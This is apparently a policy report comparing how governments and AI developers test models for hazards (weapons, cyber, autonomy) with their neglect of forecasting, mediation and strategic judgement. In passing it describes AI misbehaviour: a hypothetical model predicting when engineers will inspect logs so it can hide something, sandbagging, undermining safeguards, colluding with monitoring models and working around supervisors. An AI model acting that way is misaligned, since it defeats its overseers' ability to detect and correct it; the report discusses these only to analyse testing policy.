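# The imbalance between official testing of AI hazards and of AI coordination skills

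## Capability testing and the two groups of skills

Governments and AI companies test advanced AI models mainly for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe. They check whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems, or carry out long tasks unsupervised. Official bodies appear to do very little testing of abilities that could help people foresee dangers and agree on how to respond, such as estimating how likely an event is, finding terms that opposed parties can accept, or weighing the options in a crisis. If so, the public record covers AI's abilities unevenly, and people who rely on it may misjudge which ones are more advanced.

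Official testing means testing by a government body, or testing that a developer commits to in its published safety framework. Such a framework is a company policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and specifies what happens when a model reaches one. In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarised two years of tests on more than 30 models. The areas it listed were cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of human control, the safeguards that companies build into models, and effects on society. The list does not include forecasting, mediation or strategic judgement, but one institute's list is not conclusive, since a test can exist without its own heading. UK AISI continued its hazard testing in 2026, when it and its US counterpart jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

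### How a capability test works

A capability test is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union set out the usual steps in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They advise testers to first write down exactly which ability they want to measure, because the tasks measure it only indirectly. UK AISI tests knowledge of biology with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory technique, the output of computational tools and general biology.

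Multiple-choice answers are easy to score. For open-ended answers, experts write a rubric listing what a correct answer must contain, and a second language model usually does the grading. UK AISI calibrates these automatic graders against scores from human experts, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024).

A raw score means little without a human baseline, which is the score of people with a stated level of expertise on the same tasks. Biologists with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on UK AISI's biology questions, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms. That is about 61% of the available marks (0.38 × 1.6), so a model can score far above the PhD baseline and still miss nearly 40% of the marks.

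The result also depends on elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers do this by rewording prompts, allowing more computation, adding tools or training the model further. The tools usually come in a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software around a model that lets it run code, search the web or keep notes. UK AISI raised one leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points after two weeks of concentrated work on the harness, without changing the underlying model. A low score from a test with little elicitation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

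Elicitation can also make a score too high if testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score. The international network's rule of thumb is to adjust prompts on 70–80% of the questions and hold back the rest for the final run.

### Benchmarks, expert exercises and uplift studies

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers can run on many models. The data company Scale AI recently made one called DualChem with the US government's testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026), DualChem has 600 dual-use chemistry questions, meaning the answers could serve good or harmful ends. Scale ran it on roughly 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models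 on them.

UK AISI can finish a round of automated benchmark tests within a few days. But it cautions against making strong claims from such tests alone, because answering a list of questions does not resemble the way people use a model.

In an expert exercise, specialists examine the model's work themselves. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, cybersecurity experts at Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into stages and small tasks, then judged how language models compared with experts on each. They concluded that the models of that time might help a novice with a limited number of these tasks. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) acknowledges that nobody compared this with what people could do without a model, so the finding rested on expert opinion.

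An uplift study measures how much AI helps people by comparing participants who work with it to participants who work without it. In one study by UK AISI, people with no scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from success rates. For example, if 20 in 100 people had succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54 in 100 succeeded with the model.

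Writing a protocol is different from carrying it out. Carter Musheno makes this point in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, by comparing the protocol study with a trial of 153 participants in a real laboratory. That trial, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multistage procedure. A trial of that size can miss a modest effect, but the contrast shows how much a conclusion can depend on the kind of test. The methods are also new. NIST, the US standards agency, did not release draft guidance on uplift studies for comment until November 2026, when it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI).

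### Hazard capabilities and coordination skills

Hazard capabilities are abilities that testers examine because they could enable catastrophe. The three areas are biology and chemistry, cyber, and autonomy. The virus protocol above is a typical task in biology and chemistry. A cyber task may require a model to break into a target computer and find a short hidden text, known as a flag. Autonomy covers self-replication and automated AI research. UK AISI tests self-replication with tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider, which a model would need to do to copy itself elsewhere.

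An ability belongs in this group because of its possible use, since biologists and network defenders need much the same skills for legitimate work. CSIS includes a skill when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model's good explanation of uranium enrichment brings an ordinary user very little closer to a weapon on its own, because the user still needs centrifuges.

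Coordination skills are forecasting, mediation (including help with negotiation) and strategic judgement. A forecasting task could be to give the probability that two named governments will sign a ceasefire by 31 March. Once the date has passed, anyone can score the answer. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the governments sign and 0.49 if they do not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A single answer is almost no evidence of skill, so a test needs many questions, and the tester has to wait for the events.

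A test of mediation could use a town whose residents disagree about a new housing development. The model reads the views of both camps and drafts a statement meant to be acceptable to both. Members of each camp then rate it alongside a professional mediator's draft, without knowing who wrote which. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) warns testers not to confuse the quality they care about with the number they use to measure it. In this test, high ratings may not reflect good mediation, because a statement can win them from both sides by being too vague to commit either to anything.

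Strategic judgement is harder to measure. For example, a defence minister might learn that a neighbouring state has put its forces on alert, and ask for an assessment of three possible responses, including how the neighbour would probably react to each, what could go wrong, and which further information would change the ranking. There is no answer key for this task, because testers can observe only the result of the response the minister chose. They have to rely on expert graders, who may disagree.

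These differences affect what testers choose to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that automated grading creates pressure to test abilities that a machine can score easily. For example, a machine can check whether a model has captured the flag in a cybersecurity exercise, but assessing a compromise between angry neighbours requires the neighbours' own judgement.

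Persuasion belongs to neither group. UK AISI studies it as an effect on society, but a model that is good at changing minds is not necessarily good at finding terms that both sides would accept on reflection.

### Why the order of arrival might matter

The two groups of skills matter partly because of the order in which they arrive. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make this argument in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that some AI abilities create risks and others help people deal with those risks, for example through better forecasts of new technologies or automated negotiation between labs and states that would otherwise race each other. Which abilities come first could matter a great deal. A negotiation tool that works before a dangerous ability appears can help rivals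 agree on limits, but the same tool a year later may have little left to prevent. If the two are due to arrive close together, even a small speed-up of the helpful ability could reverse their order.

The pace of progress lends this some support. UK AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of about 1.4 in four months (2 to the power of 4/8), compared with 2 if the doubling time were four months.

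Several parts of the argument are weaker. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect markets to deliver the most profitable tools soon after they become possible, so efforts to speed them up may gain only weeks or a few months. They think less profitable tools could come many months or even years sooner, but they base this on reasoning about markets, not measurements. An ability also has to reach the people who need it, and a ministry won't benefit from an accurate forecasting system it does not trust. Some hazards have no obvious counterpart among the coordination skills. A good pandemic forecast, for example, is useful only if somebody has vaccines or masks to distribute. Forethought also concedes that coordination tools can do harm by helping a small clique hold on to power or by making an extortionist's threats more credible.

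The argument concerns when abilities arrive, and without dated measurements nobody can tell which arrived first. The time between a model gaining an ability and a published test showing it is the detection lag. Frequent tests can keep it to weeks or months. For an ability that nobody tests it has no upper limit, so a helpful skill could arrive early and go unnoticed by the institutions that might have used it. (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also want benchmarks for negotiation tools because they expect benchmarks to speed up development, which is a separate claim.)

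### More advanced, better measured, more used

When someone says that AI is "ahead" in biology, they may mean that models are better at biology than at other things, that testers know more about how well models do in biology, or that more people use AI for biology. Evidence for one claim is poor evidence for the others.

Thorough testing can show that models are weak at a skill. UK AISI tested how well models design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use, and found in 2025 that models could retrieve the right sequences from databases but struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. Conversely, a model could be excellent at forecasting even if no official test has scored it.

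Two skills are hard to rank even when both have been scored, because the scores have no common unit. An accuracy of 67% on DualChem can't be compared directly with a Brier score of 0.15. Human baselines help a little, since a tester can say that a model beats most chemists with PhDs and loses to most professional forecasters. But the ranking then depends on who took the test, and a baseline of undergraduates would make almost any skill look advanced.

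How much people use AI is a separate question from how capable it is. UK AISI reports that more than a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, but that figure doesn't measure how good the support was. Carro and colleagues distinguish capability evaluations from studies of how deployed systems affect people. Businesses may adopt a mediocre tool because it is cheap, and diplomats may ignore a good one because they cannot show it secret material.

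### What would count as comparable testing

Somebody can always point to a single forecasting test and declare the gap closed, so the comparison needs a standard. The one below largely follows the practice that UK AISI described for its own hazard tests. Testing of a coordination skill is comparable if it meets these conditions:

- Testers repeat the same tasks, or tasks they can link to earlier ones, on each new generation of leading models.
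- People with a stated level of expertise attempt the same tasks, and the testers record how much time, internet access and incentive they had.
- The testers put real effort into prompts, tools and computing, and they do this on tasks that they keep out of the final run.
- They get access to a model before its release, with enough time to finish the work.
- They publish the results as a series, so that outsiders can see when a score changed.

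Testers need somewhat different access for the two groups of skills. For hazard tests, UK AISI wants a version of the model without safety training and the ability to switch off safeguards, because testers can't measure what a model knows about pathogens if it refuses their questions. Coordination tests, which might request a probability or a draft compromise, are less likely to meet refusals. However, testers who ask an unreleased model to forecast events may not be able to score its answers until months after the release. They could include questions that resolve within weeks, but they would learn less about long-range forecasting.

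A testing body can publish a series of scores over time without making its test questions public. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks but still reports how scores have changed since 2023. In the United States, even hazard testing now falls short on publication. The testing centre there has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and in August Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing reports on particular AI systems.

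## What mandates, laws and company frameworks require

Government mandates, laws and developer safety frameworks show which skills somebody must measure. Their wording is often broad, so an institute may also be free to test skills its mandate doesn't mention.

### Government institutes

The British government set up UK AISI to study the risks of advanced AI. Its May 2025 research agenda covers cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and AI's influence on people. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the government uses the test results to inform policy, guide its work with AI companies and keep up with changing risks, and developers use them to strengthen their safeguards. The purposes the government gives do not include helping a ministry decide whether to use a model for forecasting or negotiation.

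The government also presents the institute's trends report as an authoritative picture of "what frontier AI systems can and cannot currently do". That claim is much broader than the areas the institute tests can support. Human influence is the tested area closest to a coordination skill, and UK AISI treats it as a risk and has measured it in large persuasion experiments.

The US government's AI testing centre has changed its name twice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its change from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). By 12 October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The new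 name fits President Trump's order, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as far as the law permits.

The second renaming barely changed the centre's work. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* listed six duties for the centre in 2025. The centre's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

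One of these duties is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Other dangers can also be included, but a skill still has to pose a risk to qualify.

CAISI also has a much wider duty to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The wording doesn't limit this to dangerous skills, so CAISI could compare how well American and Chinese models forecast elections or draft trade agreements without any change to its mandate. But if the comparison were designed only to rank countries and had no human baseline, officials would learn whose models negotiate better without learning whether any of them negotiates well enough for a diplomat to use.

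NIST also names agencies with which CAISI should develop and conduct evaluations, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. It does not name the State Department, which negotiates for the country. The list is open-ended, so CAISI could still work with diplomats, but it has no instructions to consult them.

NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations that helps it develop ways to measure AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) names the consortium's six task groups. Most concern general matters such as evaluation methods, documentation and bias. Only one, on chemical and biological security, has a particular field of expertise in its name.

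CAISSI's priorities may also depend on who manages it. CNA, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the head of the science office and the National Cyber Director. The cyber director has an obvious use for cyber tests, but it is less clear who in that chain of command would ask for a test of mediation.

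The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works by agreement among its members, so it cannot require them to test particular skills.

### State laws and the European code

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The Act limits that term to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyber-attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

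A developer can meet these obligations without testing any coordination skill. If a model mediates poorly, the result may be a war that better mediation would have prevented, and no investigator could trace that war to an incident involving the model. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach to catastrophic harm.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes forecasting in a list of possible sources of risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. To guide that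 search, an appendix lists capabilities that may be sources of such risk. One entry is "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", and others include offensive cyber skills, deceiving people, evading human oversight and self-replication.

Under the Code, developers have to consider forecasting skill when they identify risks, and test it if it bears on a risk they have found, but this does not oblige them to publish a score. For example, a company worried about loss of control might ask whether its model can foresee that engineers will inspect the logs on Friday, and can hide something before then. The test would have the model predict its overseers' behaviour, and the company would welcome a low score. The Code would give the company no reason to check the model's forecasts of drought or the collapse of a ceasefire.

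One company's compliance document shows how little may come of the entry. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian Act and the EU Code. For each kind of risk OpenAI sets out tiers, which are levels of ability that call for increasing caution. The tiers for loss of control concern how complex a task the model can complete, whether it can deceive, and whether it can avoid detection. None of them includes a measure of forecasting. (The public document is only a summary of the framework that the Code requires, so OpenAI may test more than it shows.)

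### What developers have committed themselves to test

OpenAI's own policy is older than these rules and goes further in some respects. When OpenAI (2026) announced the compliance document in May, it said that the company's earlier framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The current text of that framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three "tracked" categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria before OpenAI will track it:

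- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** people could not bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale or cost.
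- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the damage is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

Mediation fails the first criterion because it is hard to describe how a good compromise could lead to thousands of deaths. Forecasting might meet it, since an aggressor could use a model that predicts troop movements to time an attack, but OpenAI would then have to show that the attack was not possible with older tools. A skill's usefulness can't help it qualify, because every criterion concerns harm.

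Before OpenAI releases a model that the framework covers, it runs automated tests in each tracked category and compares the results with levels it set in advance. A report then goes to an internal group of company leaders, who can ask for a "deep dive", such as an exercise with outside experts or a study in a biological laboratory. OpenAI also promises to publish information about the tests for major releases. To get comparable treatment, a coordination skill would mostly need repeated testing, serious elicitation and publication, all of which OpenAI provides for capabilities that are dangerous enough to track.

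OpenAI also lists "research categories", dangers that it does not yet understand well enough to track but promises to work on tests for. They are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests (sandbagging), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. So even a poorly understood hazard can attract funding for better measurement, while the company makes no such commitment for forecasting or mediation.

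This framework may soon change. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would revise the framework after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and another model, Astra, showed signs of very advanced cyber skills. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the revision as a rewrite of a document that largely dates from 2023.

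No replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still assesses the model against the existing thresholds, and the announcements from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page do not include a new version. The changes OpenAI described in August concern monitoring, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and security during training. A revision along those lines would add protection against dangerous models without requiring OpenAI to measure helpful skills. OpenAI returned to similar themes on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers containing models, monitoring their behaviour and preventing misuse.

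Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, revises its policy more often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through several revisions between version 3.0 in February and version 3.4 on 8 July. The company describes it as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. The policy requires Anthropic to write a roadmap for its safety work and risk reports, which outsiders review in some cases. The main dangers in version 3.0 are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model with access to important systems, and the automation of research, and they do not include forecasting, mediation or persuasion.

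Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyber-attacks, the automation of AI research and, since September 2025, harmful manipulation. It also covers "instrumental reasoning", by which the company means a model's ability to understand its own situation and work around the people supervising it. Google DeepMind examines this kind of strategic judgement because a model with enough of it might escape human control.

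### Persuasion in and out of the frameworks

The companies' disagreement over persuasion shows how much their choice of tests depends on how they define harm. The first version of OpenAI's framework set thresholds for persuasion, the highest for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that many of the problems need solutions across society and that the risks did not meet its criteria for severe harm. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion did not meet.

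Among the critics was the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society would have to respond to persuasive AI, but did not think this excused OpenAI from doing its part. (He also consulted o3, one of OpenAI's own models, which recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a research category.)

A year later, the EU Code helped bring the subject back. OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in its compliance document, with influence operations and election interference as examples. But it calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for the skill. It says it would rather watch for abuse after release than test models beforehand.

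There is a decent case for that preference, because the success of an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, money and an audience, and a laboratory score for persuasive writing measures none of them. But a company that monitors its platform for abuse will learn more about propagandists than about how well the same model could explain one side of a dispute to the other.

### Where the documents mention coordination skills

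| Body or document | Date | Skills or risks named | Coordination skill named? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute (AI Security Institute) | Factsheet, December 2025 | Cyber, biology and chemistry, autonomy, safeguards, human influence | No; influence is the nearest | A risk to people |
| US centre, CAISSI (NIST) | Duties from June 2025, new name in autumn 2026 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons; also capabilities in general | No, but the wider duty leaves room | Foreign influence is a threat |
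| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control, and a longer list of capabilities | Yes: forecasting and strategising | Possible sources of systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes without oversight, loss of control | No | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Catastrophic harms similar to California's | No | None |
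| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cyber, self-improvement | No; strategy appears within cyber, and persuasion has gone | Part of an attack |
| Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | May 2026 | Cyber, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | No; manipulation is the nearest | A risk, without tiers |
| Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic) | Version 3.4, July 2026; risks as in version 3.0 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | No | None |
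| Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind) | Version 3, September 2025 | Weapons, cyber, AI research, manipulation, instrumental reasoning | Only strategy used against supervisors | A route to loss of control |

These documents treat forecasting, strategy and influence as sources of danger wherever they mention them. The EU Code lists forecasting with deception. OpenAI mentions strategy in its highest cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it can devise and carry out new "strategies for cyberattacks" against well-defended targets. Cooperation is also treated as a threat, since a model can undermine safeguards by colluding with the models that oversee it. None of the documents mentions mediation between people. The CAISSI mandate is a partial exception to this focus on danger, as its wider duty treats capabilities as something to compare between countries.

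This approach is reasonable because these documents set rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release, and a model's talent for drafting peace agreements has little bearing on that decision. OpenAI does mention the benefits of each tracked category. Biological skill can lead to cures, for example, and cyber skill can protect vulnerable systems. But the thresholds are meant to trigger safeguards, so OpenAI commits to finding out when a model could help a novice make a known pathogen, and not when it could help a public laboratory detect one.

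### What a test for danger can miss

Even if a regulator read the EU Code strictly and made every developer test forecasting and strategy, people who wanted to use those skills would learn less from the results than they might expect.

One reason is that testers looking for danger want to know the most a model can do. OpenAI tries to reproduce what a determined attacker could extract, so it tests with the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If a model finds a working attack in 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). The attacker can usually see which one worked. A model that writes one good draft in 20 is nearly useless to a mediator, because she cannot try the other 19 on the parties first. She needs to know how good a typical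 draft is and how bad the worst ones are.

Testing a model with its refusals removed creates a related problem. Negotiators working on a ceasefire may need to discuss the range of a missile or the inspection of a chemical stockpile. The test version could handle such a case well while the version on sale refuses to help. The test would measure the skill correctly, but negotiators who relied on the result would overestimate how much the product could help them.

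Testers also treat mistakes differently when they are looking for danger. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because the company could not rule it out. That is sensible when it leads to a stronger safeguard, but it would be a bad rule for certifying a forecasting system, since a ministry might then rely on a model that has never forecast well.

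The baseline matters too. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A foreign ministry with experienced analysts wants to know whether a model improves on what those analysts can do now.

A danger test sometimes measures a different quality from coordination skill. To test for manipulation, researchers might measure how far a conversation shifts people's opinions. In the housing dispute from the previous section, a good mediator could find terms both camps accept without changing anyone's view of the development. That mediator would score close to zero on the manipulation test, while a model that talked one camp into giving in would score highly.

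Scores on different forecasting tests can diverge in the same way. A model may be very good at guessing whether it is being tested, because tests leave clues in the text it reads, but its probabilities for next year's grain harvest could still be far off. A high score on the first task is useful evidence about evasion but doesn't reliably show how well the model forecasts harvests.

Hazard tests can still be useful for other purposes. Testers who already have a set of forecasting questions could also score the ordinary version of the model and report how often events it rated 70% likely happened. Some tests already consider benefits. For the chemistry benchmark DualChem, Scale compared models' behaviour with the risks and benefits of answering each question. FedScoop reports that the models usually answered even questions they had identified as dual-use, and that they did not become more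 likely to answer as the benefits rose and the risks fell, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

OpenAI defines one of its danger thresholds by how useful a model is. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with a 2024 baseline. OpenAI watches for this because faster research could outrun its safety work. A similar standard for diplomacy could be whether a model helps each member of a negotiating team as much as a competent junior analyst would, though both effects are difficult to measure.

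### Duties and actual testing

A written requirement does not show that anyone has done the required work. Under OpenAI's framework, company leaders can approve or reject the internal safety group's recommendations, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The company can also rewrite the framework, as it did when it dropped persuasion from it. Anthropic's policy is also voluntary. The Californian Act creates legal obligations, but it largely lets developers choose their tests for catastrophic risk.

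Government mandates can also fail for lack of people to carry them out. An Associated Press story published by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, says CAISSI hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

Organisations can also test skills that nobody has told them to test. A developer has commercial reasons to measure how well its model forecasts sales or handles a customer's complaint, and may never publish the results. Since June 2025, CAISSI has had permission to assess capabilities well beyond weapons and cyber-attacks. The first benchmark from its partnership with Scale was DualChem.

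## Counts of reports, papers, staff and money

Testers may do more or less than their written duties require, so checking for an imbalance also means counting what they have done. Governments do not appear to publish a register of their AI tests. The available substitutes are counts of charts in an official report, posts on an institute's website, tests named in company documents, research papers, exam questions, employees and dollars. These counts use different units, and one of them suggests the opposite imbalance.

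### The British institute's publications

UK AISI's trends report of December 2025 contains 25 charts. The table sorts them by main subject.

| Subject | Charts |
|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 5 |
| Cyber | 4 |
| Autonomy, including self-replication | 3 |
| Overview of the three areas above | 1 |
| Companies' safeguards | 3 |
| Persuasion | 3 |
| Emotional dependence on AI | 2 |
| Gap between open and closed models | 2 |
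| Effect of harnesses on coding | 1 |
| AI agents in finance | 1 |
| Forecasting, mediation or strategic judgement | 0 |

Thirteen charts cover hazard capabilities and none cover coordination skills, but the number of charts is a poor measure of effort. A single chart on safeguards compares an attack on companies' protections that took experts ten minutes with one that took more than seven hours.

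UK AISI plans to measure how well models predict the outcomes of experiments, as part of its future work on science. This is the closest it comes to testing forecasting, but good results would not show that a model can forecast political events.

UK AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions of the report. Its website listed no second edition by 26 October 2026, so the posts on the site are the best public guide to its work in 2026. It published 41 posts between January and 26 October. Judging by their titles and summaries, 12 mention cyber, two concern biology, and none concerns forecasting, mediation or strategic judgement. The older posts, which go back to February 2024, don't cover these skills either.

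Many of the remaining posts announce partnerships, grants or software. A few describe research on subjects other than danger. In February 2026, for example, the institute reported a pilot study, run with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks. So UK AISI does sometimes measure how useful AI is, at least when working with another part of government.

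The institute also tests more than its public output shows. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), it had until then mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, so a private forecasting test could exist. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of a published forecasting score than it would be for weapons, however, because the institute publishes scores even for biology tasks whose details it withholds. A forecasting score would usually be less sensitive, unless the questions came from classified intelligence.

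### The American centre's evaluations

In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some of unreleased models. It gave no breakdown by skill. The figure can't be compared directly with the 30 or so systems that UK AISI had tested by the end of 2025, because a model that CAISI evaluated twice would add two to its total.

The announcement suggests that most of the evaluations were for national security. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards so that it can examine capabilities relevant to national security. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government that also focuses on national security, gives feedback on the tests. This does not rule out a test of forecasting, though such a test would rarely need reduced safeguards.

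CAISI's published reports became a worse guide to its testing in June 2026, when the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy. The site's sources said that the testing continued.

The stop seems to have been partial. CAISI's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. In July the British institute's website carried the joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. Both models are Chinese, so the administration may have held back only reports on American ones, though two cases are too few to establish that. Either way, a fall in published reports after June would not mean that CAISI was testing less.

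Some of the centre's work has little to do with hazards. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which runs a shared platform where federal agencies try out AI tools. According to *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026), CAISI will supply ways to measure how those tools perform in practice, including on tasks specific to an agency's mission. For a foreign ministry, such a task might be comparing two drafts of a treaty. Smith mentions no diplomatic tasks, but agencies could use the agreement to ask for one to be included.

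The centre's stated priorities are also broad. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. The centre's earlier news items on NIST's website were mostly about partnerships and guidance, including advice on the statistics of evaluations. Counting every CAISI publication as hazard testing would therefore exaggerate the imbalance.

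Other parts of NIST also test models or help to test them. One group in its AI consortium works with IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* says that the group looks for solutions to flawed reasoning, misinformation and leaks of sensitive information, so that intelligence analysts can use language models. Analysts need strategic judgement, but finding a model's errors is only part of measuring that judgement. NIST's newer platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, will grade models on exclusive data in "select areas", according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

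### Staff and money

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. That would put UK AISI's budget at just under $90 million and its funding per employee at less than twice CAISI's. The comparison is approximate because these are secondary figures and Transformer does not give the budget or headcount behind its ratios.

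The American budget may grow. The president requested $27 million for 2027, including a $16 million expansion for rapid tests of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of progress in AI. A House bill would authorise $20 million, the most the appropriations committee's ceiling allows.

None of these figures is broken down by skill, so they don't show how much either institute spends on biology or forecasting. They do show that the American centre is small. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million budget would pay for 42 people if it spent nothing on computing or rent. Two people working full time on forecasting and mediation would cost $700,000, or nearly 5% of the budget.

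Scarcity may therefore explain part of the imbalance in the United States, since every new area takes staff from an old one. It explains less in Britain, where UK AISI has much more money but has published no test of these skills.

IFP's plan for a better-funded CAISI suggests that more money alone would not change the priorities. IFP estimates that the centre needs up to $84 million a year, including $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards and $13.7 million to monitor AI and run tests. Its examples of critical risks are weapons, cyber vulnerabilities, Chinese propaganda and hidden backdoors in models. IFP assigns few staff to general abilities because it thinks companies already test those well, a reason that applies to mediation only if companies test it too.

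### Tests in company documents

Developers usually publish a system card, or model card, with a major release, describing the model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, says about half of the evaluations in these cards measure general abilities, such as coding and writing, and half measure dangers. It does not list the cards it looked at or say how it counted, so the claim is a rough impression.

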